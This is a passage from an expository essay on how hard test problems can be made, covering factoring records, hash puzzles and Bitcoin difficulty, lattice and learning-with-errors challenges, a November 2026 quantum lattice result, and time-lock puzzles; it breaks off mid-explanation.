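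However, the constant at the front of the exponent is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the ordinary sieve. Faisal cites an audit that puts the crossover at about 60 trillion bits. Comparing the main terms of the formulas gives the same figure for where the new algorithm overtakes the 1992 one. If the heuristic formula is correct, the new algorithm never overtakes the ordinary sieve, because their formulas differ only in the constant. The new algorithm is therefore a galactic algorithm, like the ones that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

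The proof gives an upper bound on the difficulty of factoring, but makers of hard problems need a lower bound. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said the work does not change the basis for recommended RSA key lengths.

### What a rung measures

A challenge number of fixed size keeps getting easier to factor. Danilov and Popovyan factored a 180-digit number on a few home computers (*Factorization of RSA-180*, 2010). In tests by Stamm-Wilbrandt, a recent home processor factored RSA-100, the smallest of the 1991 numbers, in about an hour and a half. If the formula holds between 829 and 862 bits, Lu's code would factor RSA-250 for about $160,000.

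Hardware accounts for only part of the fall. Boudot and colleagues also set a record for discrete logarithms, a related problem that the number field sieve solves in much the same way. Their sieving for a 795-bit case took 25% less time than the previous team needed for 768 bits on similar hardware. They credit carefully chosen settings and some old ideas that no one had used at that scale.

Solving RSA-896 thus depends on money, machines and programming as well as method. To compare two solvers by ability, a tester would have to give them the same hardware and budget, then see how large a semiprime each can factor. Large differences in efficiency look small on this scale. If a solver that can factor 896-bit semiprimes becomes ten times more efficient, it gets about 85 bits further.

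Much larger numbers test whether a solver who hasn't seen the primes has a fundamentally better method or a large quantum computer. With the methods behind the 2026 records, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 10¹² GPU-years, which no budget could cover. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that rumours of a fundamentally better method circulated in November.

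Testers learn much less from a failure at 2,048 bits. A solver with the same 30 GPU-years and a method 1,000 times more efficient than Weis's would reach only about 1,170 bits. To detect an improvement of that size, testers need semiprimes of intermediate sizes, which they can take from the remaining challenge numbers or generate themselves.

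## Can hash puzzles set difficulty one bit at a time?

Each bit of difficulty added to a hash puzzle doubles the expected work of solving it, whereas a semiprime near 896 bits must be about 25 bits longer to double the work of factoring it.

The puzzles use a *cryptographic hash function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to invert. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, splits the message into 512-bit blocks and produces a 256-bit hash. It mixes each block into eight 32-bit registers in 64 steps, using additions, rotations and bitwise logic.

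A *preimage* of a hash is an input that produces it. To solve a *partial preimage* puzzle, a solver needs only an input whose hash begins with k given bits, often all zeros. For example, if a solver applies SHA-256 to "Hello, world!0", "Hello, world!1" and so on, the first input whose hash begins with 16 zero bits is "Hello, world!4250".

### Expected work and luck

If hashes behave like random bits, each new input succeeds with probability p = 2^(−k). Let E be the expected number of trials. The solver makes one trial and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 2^k.

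The chance that t trials all fail is (1 − p)^t, which is approximately e^(−t/2^k). Half of all searches finish within 0.69 × 2^k trials, but 37% are still unfinished after the average of 2^k. A 99% chance of success takes ln 100 × 2^k trials, about 4.6 times the average. The "Hello, world!" search took 4,251 trials against an average of 65,536, and about 6% of searches finish that quickly.

Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, measured 151 million hashes a second on a ten-core Apple M4 processor for SHA-256 cut down to 20 steps. The full function has 3.2 times as many steps, which suggests about 47 million hashes a second.

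| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trials | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Expected time on the M4 | 0.02 seconds | 6.5 hours |
| Time for a 99% chance of success | 0.1 seconds | 30 hours |

A maker can reduce the role of luck by setting 256 separate puzzles of 32 bits instead of one of 40 bits. The expected total is still 2^40 trials, but the standard deviation falls from about 100% of the average to about 6%.

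### Hashcash and Bitcoin

Adam Back announced Hashcash, an email system that uses these puzzles, in March 1997, as Bitcoin Magazine's *The Genesis Files* recounts. The sender attaches the answer to a small puzzle, like a postage stamp, and the recipient checks it with one hash. The work is trivial for one message but not for a million. In *Hashcash*, Back (2002) also describes a version in which a server issues each user a fresh challenge.

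Bitcoin is the largest current use of hash puzzles. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger. They vary the block's contents until its hash, from two rounds of SHA-256, falls below a target number. A target of 2^(256−k) requires k leading zero bits, but the target can also lie between two powers of two, so difficulty can be adjusted in steps much finer than one bit.

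After every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin's software resets the target so that blocks arrive every ten minutes on average. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the 2,016 blocks up to 27 November took 13 days instead of 14, so the software made the puzzle 7.61% harder, which is about a tenth of a bit. The new difficulty is 145.09 trillion, in units of roughly 2^32 hashes, or about 6.2 × 10^23 hashes per block. Miners therefore now solve a 79-bit puzzle about every ten minutes. When Bitcoin started in 2009, the puzzle had 32 bits.

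The difficulty falls when miners switch machines off. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that it fell from a peak of 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to a low of 124.93 trillion in June 2026, a drop of about a third of a bit.

Even at this size, the time between blocks still depends on luck. On 26 November the network went 98 minutes and 19 seconds without a block, according to the Taiwanese news report *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (品傳媒, 2026). When blocks average ten minutes apart, about one gap in 19,000 is at least that long, or about one every four months.

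The number of bits fixes the expected work but not the time it takes. The Bitcoin network performs 2^40 hashes in about a nanosecond, compared with 6.5 hours for the M4. Miners can divide the search among any number of machines, but extra machines would not speed up a chain of hashes where each one needs the result of the last. Bits are also hard to compare between families of problems. Mining a Bitcoin block takes about 30 times as many operations as the 74-bit estimate for factoring RSA-260, but a mining operation is a hash on a purpose-built chip, while a factoring operation is a step in a sieve.

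### Puzzles whose maker knows the answer

Proof of work gives the maker no answer key. A maker who wants one can plant a secret instead:

1. Choose a set of 2^k possible secrets, such as all strings of 40 bits, and tell the solver what the set is.
2. Draw one secret from the set at random, along with a fresh random string called a *salt*.
3. Hash the salt followed by the secret, then publish the salt and the whole hash.

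Without the salt, a solver could hash all 2^40 strings once and look up the answer to every later puzzle. Factoring semiprimes in batches poses the same danger.

The solver tries the secrets one after another and never needs to repeat one, so the search cannot take more than 2^k trials.

| | Proof of work | Planted secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver receives | k bits that the hash must begin with | A whole hash and a set of 2^k inputs |
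| Expected trials | 2^k | about 2^(k−1) |
| Trials for a 99% chance of success | 4.6 × 2^k | 0.99 × 2^k |
| Maker's expected work per solved example | 2^k hashes | one hash |

The last row matters most for training data. At the M4's speed, hashing a million planted 40-bit secrets takes about 0.02 seconds, while solving a million 40-bit proof-of-work puzzles would take more than 700 years.

A website makes a planted puzzle whenever it stores a hash of a user's password instead of the password. If the user picked from a list of a million common passwords, someone who steals the hash faces a 20-bit puzzle, even though the hash has 256 bits.

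A maker can also combine the two designs by hashing a long random input and publishing only the first k bits of the result. The solver then faces an open-ended search that takes 2^k trials on average, but the maker knows one answer. The first version of Hashcash was similar, except that the known input was public and the solver had to find another input that matched. The Bitcoin Wiki calls this a partial second preimage.

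As with planted formulas, a hash puzzle may have answers other than the maker's, so a grader should hash the submitted input and check the result. If the maker publishes only 40 bits of the hash of a 40-bit secret, on average one other possible secret also matches. A whole hash has many preimages too, but nearly all of them are outside the set of possible secrets. Wain calculates that each 256-bit hash has about 2^184 preimages among 55-byte messages.

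### A proof for an ideal hash function

Theorists can prove that no method beats trial and error if the hash function is a *random oracle*, an imaginary table that gives every possible input an independent, uniformly random output. A solver can learn an output only by looking up its input.

Suppose a solver has made some look-ups without success. Whatever they showed, and however cleverly the solver chooses the next input, its output is independent of all the earlier ones. It therefore begins with the k required bits with probability exactly 2^(−k). The chance that at least one of q look-ups succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances, q/2^k. The solver may also submit an input without looking it up, which adds one more chance:

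probability of success ≤ (q + 1)/2^k

A solver needs at least 2^(k−1) − 1 look-ups to succeed half the time. With k = 40, a billion look-ups give a chance of success below 0.1%. The same limit holds for a planted secret, apart from a negligible chance of an accidental match, because looking up a wrong secret reveals only that it is wrong.

The proof places no limit on how much the solver computes between look-ups, so it would hold even if P = NP, but it does assume an ordinary computer. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about 0.79 × 2^(k/2) evaluations of the hash, which for k = 40 is about 820,000 instead of 1.1 trillion. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better against a random oracle, so a maker can restore the original security level by doubling k. The evaluations must run one after another, so a single quantum computer would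 have to perform about a billion per second to find a Bitcoin block in ten minutes.

Neither bound applies to SHA-256, because its outputs are not independent. About a page of code determines all of them, whereas a random table covering the 256-bit inputs alone would fill 2^264 bits. A solver can analyse that code as well as run it. For example, the solver can write the code as a logical formula, as Hen did with multiplication, and a fast enough method for satisfying formulas would find preimages directly.

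In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2000) constructed signature and encryption schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Such a scheme reveals its secret key to anyone who submits a short program that reproduces the hash function. Anyone can do this for a real hash function because its code is public, but no such program exists for a random oracle. These schemes are artificial and don't suggest that SHA-256 is weak, but they rule out any general theorem that security proofs using a random oracle also hold for real hash functions.

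### Attacks on real hash functions

The evidence about real hash functions comes from attempts to break them. People often call MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions, broken because researchers have found *collisions*, pairs of different messages with the same hash. A collision is much easier to find than a preimage because the solver can choose both messages. Trial and error finds a collision for an n-bit hash after about 2^(n/2) hashes.

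Attacks have weakened preimage resistance much less. The table lists preimages that someone has found separately from attacks that would take fewer operations than trial and error but still far too many to run.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in the hash | 128 | 160 | 256 |
| Steps in the full function | 64 | 80 | 64 |
| Most steps attacked in theory | 64 | 62 | 47 |
| Most steps inverted in practice | 29 | 24 | 20 |

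*Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search* (Sasaki and Aoki, 2009) describes an attack on full MD5 that takes 2^123.4 operations instead of 2^128 and uses over a petabyte of memory. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on that attack and extends the SHA-256 record from 45 steps to 47. The 47-step attack takes 2^255.6 operations, about a quarter fewer than trial and error. The SHA-1 figure is for two-block messages, and the record for one block is 56 steps.

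None of these attacks makes a 40-bit puzzle easier, because trial and error already solves it in 2^40 hashes. A bigger concern for the scale is that a solver may do each trial with less computation. In *Preimage Attacks on One-Block MD4, 63-Step MD5 and More*, Aoki and Sasaki reduced the work of exhaustive search on MD5 to the equivalent of 2^127 hashes just by reordering the calculation. Reductions like this can shift the scale by about one bit.

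People have found preimages only for much shorter versions. In *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256 using parameterized SAT solver*, Zaikin (2026) wrote the reduced functions as logical formulas and tuned the solver Kissat to them. For SHA-256, the search took one second for 17 steps and 25 seconds for 18 steps on a single processor core. For 19 steps, it took 18.5 hours on 192 cores, about 500,000 times as much computation as for 18.

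The number of steps is therefore a poor way to set difficulty. To get smaller increases, Zaikin replaced some of the 32 message bits in the last step with constants, which gives 31 problems between one step count and the next.

In November Wain published preimages for 19 and 20 steps that also follow SHA-256's rules for padding a message, which Zaikin had left out. The 19-step search typically takes 20 seconds on one core, after 18 seconds of preparation. The 20-step search takes about 2^46.6 reduced hashes, or 191 hours on the M4. A month of work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had not produced a working attack, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon then found the algebra behind this attack. In Wain's construction, each further step adds a 32-bit condition. Unless someone finds a way to avoid that condition, 21 steps would take about 2^79 hashes, as many as it takes to mine a Bitcoin block.

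### Near misses

Hash puzzles are the clearest example of problems that are hard because they have no structure to exploit. The hash of "Hello, world!4249" begins with the hexadecimal digits c004, and that of "Hello, world!4250" begins with 0000. Nothing about the first hash suggests that the next will start with four zeros. Even if a hash matches 39 of the 40 required bits, changing the input slightly produces a new hash with the same 2^(−40) chance of matching all 40 as any other.

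If a guess has 39 of a planted secret's 40 bits right, its hash still differs from the published one in about 128 of 256 bits, as it would for a completely wrong guess. The puzzle's maker can see how close the guess was and could award partial credit, but that credit would only reward luck.

In a proof-of-work search, the expected number of trials remaining is always 2^k, no matter how many have failed. Someone running the number field sieve, by contrast, can use their progress to estimate how much work remains.

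This lack of structure is deliberate. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) explains that designers try to remove every pattern that would let an attacker describe the calculation more simply. They alternate operations such as addition and exclusive-or because each destroys patterns that the other would preserve.

Aumasson concludes that language models won't break established hash functions, and adds that experts have attacked these designs for thousands of hours with little success. The argument from design is stronger than the argument from failed attacks, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the 3SUM conjecture had also survived long scrutiny, and AI models refuted both within three months of Aumasson's post.

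Mixing also takes many steps to remove all structure. Wain's 20-step attack sets two intermediate register values to all ones, which stops some other values from affecting the calculation. A solver can then handle the problem as two almost independent parts. The attack produces near misses that satisfy every condition except one 32-bit equation. Each near miss takes about 24,000 hashes to produce, and about one in four billion of them also satisfies that equation. Nobody has published a way to make useful near misses for all 64 steps.

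## What do lattice challenges add?

Theorists have proved that random instances of some lattice problems are as hard as the worst instances of a related problem. Hash puzzles lack this kind of evidence of difficulty. Lattice problems also underlie the encryption standards that are replacing RSA, so many people have tried to solve them, and several public challenges have been set up.

A *lattice* is the set of points you can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, which form a *basis*. For example, (13, 13) and (18, 19) are a basis of a lattice in the plane. The *shortest vector problem* is to find the lattice's shortest nonzero vector. Here it is (3, 1), which equals 3 × (13, 13) − 2 × (18, 19). The vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 4) are a basis of the same lattice, and anyone who has that basis can see the answer at once. The maker of a challenge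 can therefore publish a basis of long vectors and keep a short basis as a trapdoor.

In two dimensions, a solver needs only repeated subtraction to find the shortest vector of a lattice. For example, subtracting (13, 13) from (18, 19) leaves (5, 6), and subtracting (5, 6) twice from (13, 13) leaves (3, 1), the shortest vector. In several hundred dimensions, no published method finds the shortest vector of a typical lattice in a practical time.

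### Equations with errors

Oded Regev introduced *learning with errors* (LWE) in 2005. The maker of an LWE problem picks a secret list of numbers and publishes equations about them that are each slightly wrong. All arithmetic is modulo some number q, keeping only the remainder after division by q.

Take q = 17 and the secret x = 4, y = 11. Two correct equations are:

- 3x + 5y = 16
- 6x + 2y = 12

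Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 8y = 3. Since 8 × 15 leaves remainder 1 on division by 17, multiplying both sides by 15 gives y = 45, which is 11 modulo 17, and then x = 4. This is Gaussian elimination again, and it would be just as routine with hundreds of unknowns.

Now suppose the maker changes each right-hand side by −1, 0 or 1 and publishes 15 and 13. The same steps give 8y = 0, so y = 0 and x = 5. Elimination multiplied the errors of size 1, which changed y by 6. With more unknowns, the errors soon grow large enough to hide the answer.

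A solver can still try all nine combinations of errors in the two equations, which gives nine candidates for the secret. A third equation, 2x + 7y = 1, again with an error of at most 1, rules out every candidate except (4, 11). But the number of combinations triples with each extra unknown, so 512 unknowns would give 3^512 combinations, or about 2^811. The noisy parity equations used to hide solutions in formulas are essentially this problem with q = 2.

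LWE is also a lattice problem. As x and y run through all whole numbers, the three left-hand sides modulo 17 form a lattice in three dimensions. The secret corresponds to the lattice point (16, 12, 0), and the maker published (15, 13, 1). The two points differ by only (−1, 1, 1), so a solver can recover the secret by finding the lattice point nearest to the published one. By adding the published point to the lattice, the solver can turn this into a search for an unusually short vector.

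### The public challenges

The Technical University of Darmstadt hosts the best-known challenges. They differ in whether anyone ever had the answers.

| Series | Task | Did anyone know the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice Challenge (2008) | Find a vector below a stated length | No, but a proof shows that one exists |
| SVP Challenge (2010) | Find a vector at most 5% longer than the expected shortest length | No |
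| LWE Challenge (2016) | Recover the secret | No, although every instance has a planted secret |

The Lattice Challenge uses a construction that Miklós Ajtai published in 1996. A counting argument replaces the planted solution, so the maker knows that a short solution exists without having found one. Suppose the maker writes two random linear expressions modulo 17 in nine unknowns. The expressions have 17 × 17 = 289 possible pairs of values, but there are 512 ways to set the unknowns to 0 or 1, so two settings must give the same pair. Subtracting one of these settings from the other gives a short solution to the equations that set both expressions to 0 modulo 17, with every entry −1, 0 or 1.

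For the SVP Challenge, a public program uses a seed to generate a random lattice of any chosen dimension. A standard estimate for random lattices gives the expected length of the shortest vector, and the challenge accepts vectors up to 5% longer than that. A 180-dimensional lattice should have about 6,500 vectors within this limit, so a grader measures the submitted vector and doesn't need a stored answer.

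Each LWE Challenge instance has n unknowns, with n between 40 and 120, and n² published equations. The modulus q is the smallest prime above n², and the noise has a standard deviation between 0.5% and 7% of q. The easiest instance has 40 unknowns, 1,600 equations, q = 1601 and a noise standard deviation of about 8. Several computers generated the instances jointly, so none of them ever held a whole secret. Solvers therefore don't have to trust that someone destroyed a hard drive, as they did with RSA Data Security's challenge.

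A solver must also trust the maker not to make an instance unsolvable by adding too much noise. Eric Crockett and Chris Peikert addressed this in a 2016 set of challenges for a structured version of LWE. They published 32 instances for each choice of parameters, used a public source of random numbers to select one, and revealed the secrets of the other 31. A maker who had included one bad instance would have had a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

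In 2021 Léo Ducas, Marc Stevens and Wessel van Woerden solved the SVP Challenge in 180 dimensions. The computation took 51.6 days on one server with four GPUs and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Others have since solved instances a few dimensions larger. In 2022 Wenwen Xia and colleagues reported solving an LWE Challenge instance with 90 unknowns at the lowest noise level.

### Lattice reduction

These records rely on *lattice reduction*, which replaces a basis of long vectors with one of shorter vectors. The LLL algorithm of 1982 extends the subtraction method to many dimensions by working on neighbouring pairs of vectors. It runs in polynomial time, but in high dimensions the shortest vector it finds is usually far longer than the shortest one in the lattice.

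The BKZ algorithm works on blocks of β vectors. It finds a shortest vector within each block, puts it into the basis, moves along by one and repeats. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take exponentially longer, so block size is the main measure of an attack's strength. *Recursive lattice reduction* (2023) describes another way to use a shortest-vector solver for small dimensions, with essentially the same trade-off between block size and quality.

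The fastest known method for a large block is *sieving*. The solver collects a huge list of lattice vectors, subtracts pairs that lie close together to get shorter ones, and repeats. For β dimensions, the best version takes about 2^(0.292β) steps and stores about 2^(0.208β) vectors. Each extra dimension therefore adds about 22% to the work, and three or four double it, so challenge designers can adjust the difficulty in small steps.

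Near misses are useful in lattice challenges, unlike in hash puzzles. A somewhat short vector helps the solver find shorter ones, and a grader can rank two failed attempts by the lengths of their vectors. But only someone working on the lattice can see this progress. If a guess at an LWE secret has one wrong entry, the resulting errors look nearly as random as those from a completely wrong guess.

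### From parameters to a security level

Programs called estimators calculate which block size an attack needs. BKZ applied to a lattice of d dimensions finds a vector of about δ^d times the lattice's scale, where

δ = [ (πβ)^(1/β) × β / (2πe) ]^(1/(2(β − 1)))

For LLL, δ is about 1.02 in practice. For blocks of 405 it is about 1.004. A common rule is that an attack on LWE with noise of standard deviation σ, using m equations, succeeds when

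σ√β ≤ δ^(2β − d − 1) × q^(m/d)

where d = m + n + 1. The left side is the expected length of the part of the noise vector that falls in the last block. The right side is the length of the vector that BKZ would otherwise find there. When the noise is shorter, it stands out.

ML-KEM is the main US standard for agreeing on encryption keys in a way meant to resist quantum computers. Its smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has 512 unknowns, q = 3329 and noise of about 1.22. With 490 equations, both sides of the rule equal about 24.5 when β is about 405. The sieving exponent is then 0.292 × 405, giving a security level of about 118 bits.

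But this figure counts only the main term for a single block. The designers' more detailed estimate was 2^151 elementary logic operations, and they thought known uncertainties could move it to between 2^135 and 2^165. So estimates for the same parameters range over almost 50 bits, because researchers count different things and nobody can run the attack.

The same rule gives a block size of about 145 for the LWE Challenge instance with 90 unknowns. Going from the 180 dimensions solved in 2021 to 405 would multiply the sieving work by about 2^66 and require a list of about 2^84 vectors. As with factoring, the largest solved challenges are far smaller than the sizes people use in practice.

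### Training a network to find the secret

Each LWE equation can serve as a training example, with the coefficients as the input and the noisy right-hand side as the label. In a series of attacks called SALSA, Emily Wenger, Kristin Lauter and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the label. Once a network does better than chance, the attacker alters one coefficient and checks whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the corresponding entry of the secret is probably zero.

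The first version, in 2022, handled up to 128 unknowns, but each secret was all zeros except for three or four ones. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, so a simple program could test them all almost immediately. A 2023 version recovered secrets with 60 ones among 350 unknowns, where there are far too many possibilities to test them all. A 2024 version reached 1,024 unknowns, but its secrets again had few ones.

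These later attacks relied heavily on lattice reduction, which the researchers used to shrink the coefficients before training so that the pattern would be easier to learn. In 2024 members of the group showed that, after this reduction, an attacker can recover the secret without a neural network by guessing the few entries that remain hard and finding the rest with simple statistics. None of these attacks comes close to breaking ML-KEM-512, in which about 350 of the secret's 512 entries are nonzero and q is much smaller relative to the noise.

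### Worst case to average case

The shortcuts in planted formulas arose because the way instances were generated favoured easy ones. Ajtai's 1996 theorem limits this risk for lattices. It shows that an efficient method for solving the random equations behind the Lattice Challenge would also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest. Nobody has proved anything similar for random semiprimes.

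The proof turns any lattice into random-looking instances:

1. Start with some moderately short vectors of the lattice.
2. Combine them at random and add random noise, broad enough that the resulting points look uniformly distributed within a cell of the lattice.
3. Read off the coordinates of these points modulo q. They form a random instance.
4. Ask the solver for a short solution, and add up the original points with that solution as coefficients.
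5. The result, after removing the noise, is a lattice vector shorter than those in step 1. Repeat until the vectors stop shrinking.

Regev proved the corresponding theorem for LWE, except that the method it produces runs on a quantum computer. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) announced a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. By Regev's theorem, this would have given a way to approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. Other researchers found an error within days, and Chen withdrew the claim.

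These theorems provide little evidence about the difficulty of instances of practical size. For the easiest LWE Challenge instance, with 40 unknowns, Regev's theorem converts a solver into a method that gets within a factor of about 3,200 of the shortest length, ignoring slower-growing terms. LLL already provably gets within a factor of about 270 in 40 dimensions. The problem that the theorem guarantees a solver could handle is therefore easy at this size, so the theorem gives no reason to think the challenge is hard.

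At larger sizes, the guarantee weakens because the method must call the solver so many times. Suppose someone solved instances with n = 512 unknowns in 2^100 steps, and the proof needed n^10 = 2^90 calls. The resulting lattice method would take 2^190 steps, but sieving already finds the shortest vector in 512 dimensions in about 2^150. A serious break of LWE at that size would therefore not contradict current beliefs about how hard lattice problems are.

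Real systems also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Regev's proof needs noise with a standard deviation of at least about 0.8√n, which is 18 for 512 unknowns, but ML-KEM-512 uses noise with a standard deviation of only 1.22. Theorists also have good reasons to think that finding such loose approximations is not NP-hard, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would probably not establish that the worst instances are hard. The theorems are best read as evidence that the random distribution has no built-in weakness. Designers still have to choose sizes based on the computing resources that the best known attacks require.

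### Structure added for efficiency

An unstructured instance with 512 unknowns and 512 equations has a table of 262,144 coefficients. ML-KEM-512 needs only 1,024, because it builds its table from four polynomials with 256 coefficients each, using the rule that x^256 = −1.

With the smaller rule x⁴ = −1, the coefficients of the polynomial 3 + x + 4x² + 2x³ form the first row of a 4 × 4 table: 3, 1, 4, 2. Multiplying the polynomial by x moves each coefficient one place to the right and the last one to the front with its sign changed, which gives the second row, −2, 3, 1, 4. Multiplying by x twice more gives the other two rows. Polynomials with such a rule form a *power-of-two cyclotomic ring*, and lattices made from several of them are *module lattices*. The number of coefficients in each polynomial is the *degree*, and the number of polynomial components is the *rank*.

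*On Structured Lattices in Cryptology* (Bambury, 2025) links the choice of structured lattices for the first standards to efficiency. A public key takes 800 bytes in ML-KEM-512 and 9,616 bytes in FrodoKEM-640, which is designed for a similar security level but doesn't use this structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure, so both kinds of lattice are equally hard to break this way. Estimators also ignore the structure and rate the two kinds as equally hard.

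### The quantum result of November 2026

Researchers have long looked for a fast quantum attack on lattices. Regev showed in 2002 how to turn lattice problems into the *dihedral coset problem*, where each quantum state combines an unknown number with the same number shifted by a secret, and the solver must find the shift. This conversion makes the range of possible shifts so large, about 2^(n²), that the best general quantum algorithm is slower than classical attacks. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for a variant, but the algorithm needs more quantum states than a standard LWE instance can supply.

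In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim in August. They proved that the algorithm discards information it would need, so no correction to Simon's analysis could make the algorithm work.

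Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, four months after Claude recovered keys for a small challenge version of the lattice signature scheme HAWK (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, 2026). Unreleased Claude models produced the new research. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company gave drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November.

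The title of the main paper came out early. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew of the result, posted a hash of the title to prove that he knew. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

The paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Some of the recipients of the drafts belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers that had formed to assess discoveries of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for degree n and rank k, as

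n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some fixed power of k and polynomial factors are left out. For a fixed rank, this is n^O(log n), the same kind of growth as exhaustive search for a planted clique. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling the degree from 256 to 512 would raise the cost only from 2^64 to 2^81.

The real exponent is far larger at these sizes. CIRG calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 this way, under assumptions that favour the attacker. By the estimates above, the older attacks need roughly 2^118 to 2^151 operations, and they run on classical computers, whose operations are much easier to perform. The new algorithm is therefore galactic, meaning that it would beat the older attacks only on problems too large to be used in practice.

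ML-KEM's three versions also keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank from 2 to 3 and 4, and the algorithm gains least when the rank grows. Aaronson at first wrote that structured versions of LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After reading the paper, he added in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation needed is exponential in a power of the rank. The effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve on that scaling. The signature standard FN-DSA is more exposed in principle, because its larger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024.

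The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported that its search found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG called this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers, but expects the attack on structured ones to improve.

The same assessment mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's result, that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time. The refutation's own algorithms help only on formulas too large to store, so these attacks are unlikely to matter at practical sizes in their present form.

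### What the standards bodies and cryptographers advised

On 3 December NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the post-quantum standards, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards. It urged organizations to switch to the standards faster and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given the rapid advances in AI. CIRG also recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine systems that depend on different mathematics.

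The day before NIST's statement, US agencies had announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing these unpublished findings with the lattice papers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes the lattice result as reassuring because it shows that AI companies have examined the standards and this was the best attack they found. How reassuring this is depends on how hard they looked. CIRG asked the companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they spent on each. That information would make a failed attack much stronger evidence of difficulty.

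### The price of a shorter key

Aaronson recalls that when NIST chose structured lattices, he asked why it would "dance on the ledge" by accepting extra algebraic structure just to shorten the keys. The new algorithm exploits that structure. It also weakens the worst-case theorems for structured LWE. Those theorems assume only that problems on structured lattices are hard in the worst case, and the algorithm solves some of those worst-case problems in quasi-polynomial time.

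A construction's extra algebra can also fail without any attack on the underlying problem. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, several of them based on lattices. Every failure was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. For example, one construction was a commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single message, but the user could open the commitment to any message.

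Someone who makes test problems has little reason to accept these risks. Short keys matter to a web browser that opens thousands of connections, but a test problem can use an unstructured table, which takes only about 390 kilobytes for 512 unknowns. The SVP and LWE Challenges already use unstructured lattices, and the November 2026 results do not change their difficulty estimates.

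## Can a puzzle force a solver to take time?

The security levels of lattice problems, semiprimes and hash puzzles all measure total work, which a solver can finish sooner by using more machines. Extra machines don't help with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. The longest chain of such steps sets a minimum time. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but 512 machines could add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. To force a solver to take time, a puzzle needs a chain that is nearly as long as the total work.

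### A chain of squarings

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. A bidder could seal a bid until an auction closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years. Encrypting the message with a short key and throwing the key away would not work well because, as with a planted hash puzzle, a thousand machines could search for the key a thousand times faster than one, and a lucky solver might find it early.

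Their *time-lock puzzle* uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes. In its simplest form, the task is to compute 2^(2^t) modulo n. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times modulo n. With n = 8633, the first ten results are 4, 16, 256, 5105, 6631, 2292, 4400, 4814, 3624 and 2583.

The maker knows the primes p and q, and so can calculate φ = (p − 1) × (q − 1). Euler proved that 2^φ leaves remainder 1 on division by n when n is odd, so the maker can replace any exponent with its remainder on division by φ. If t is 1,000,000, the maker proceeds as follows:

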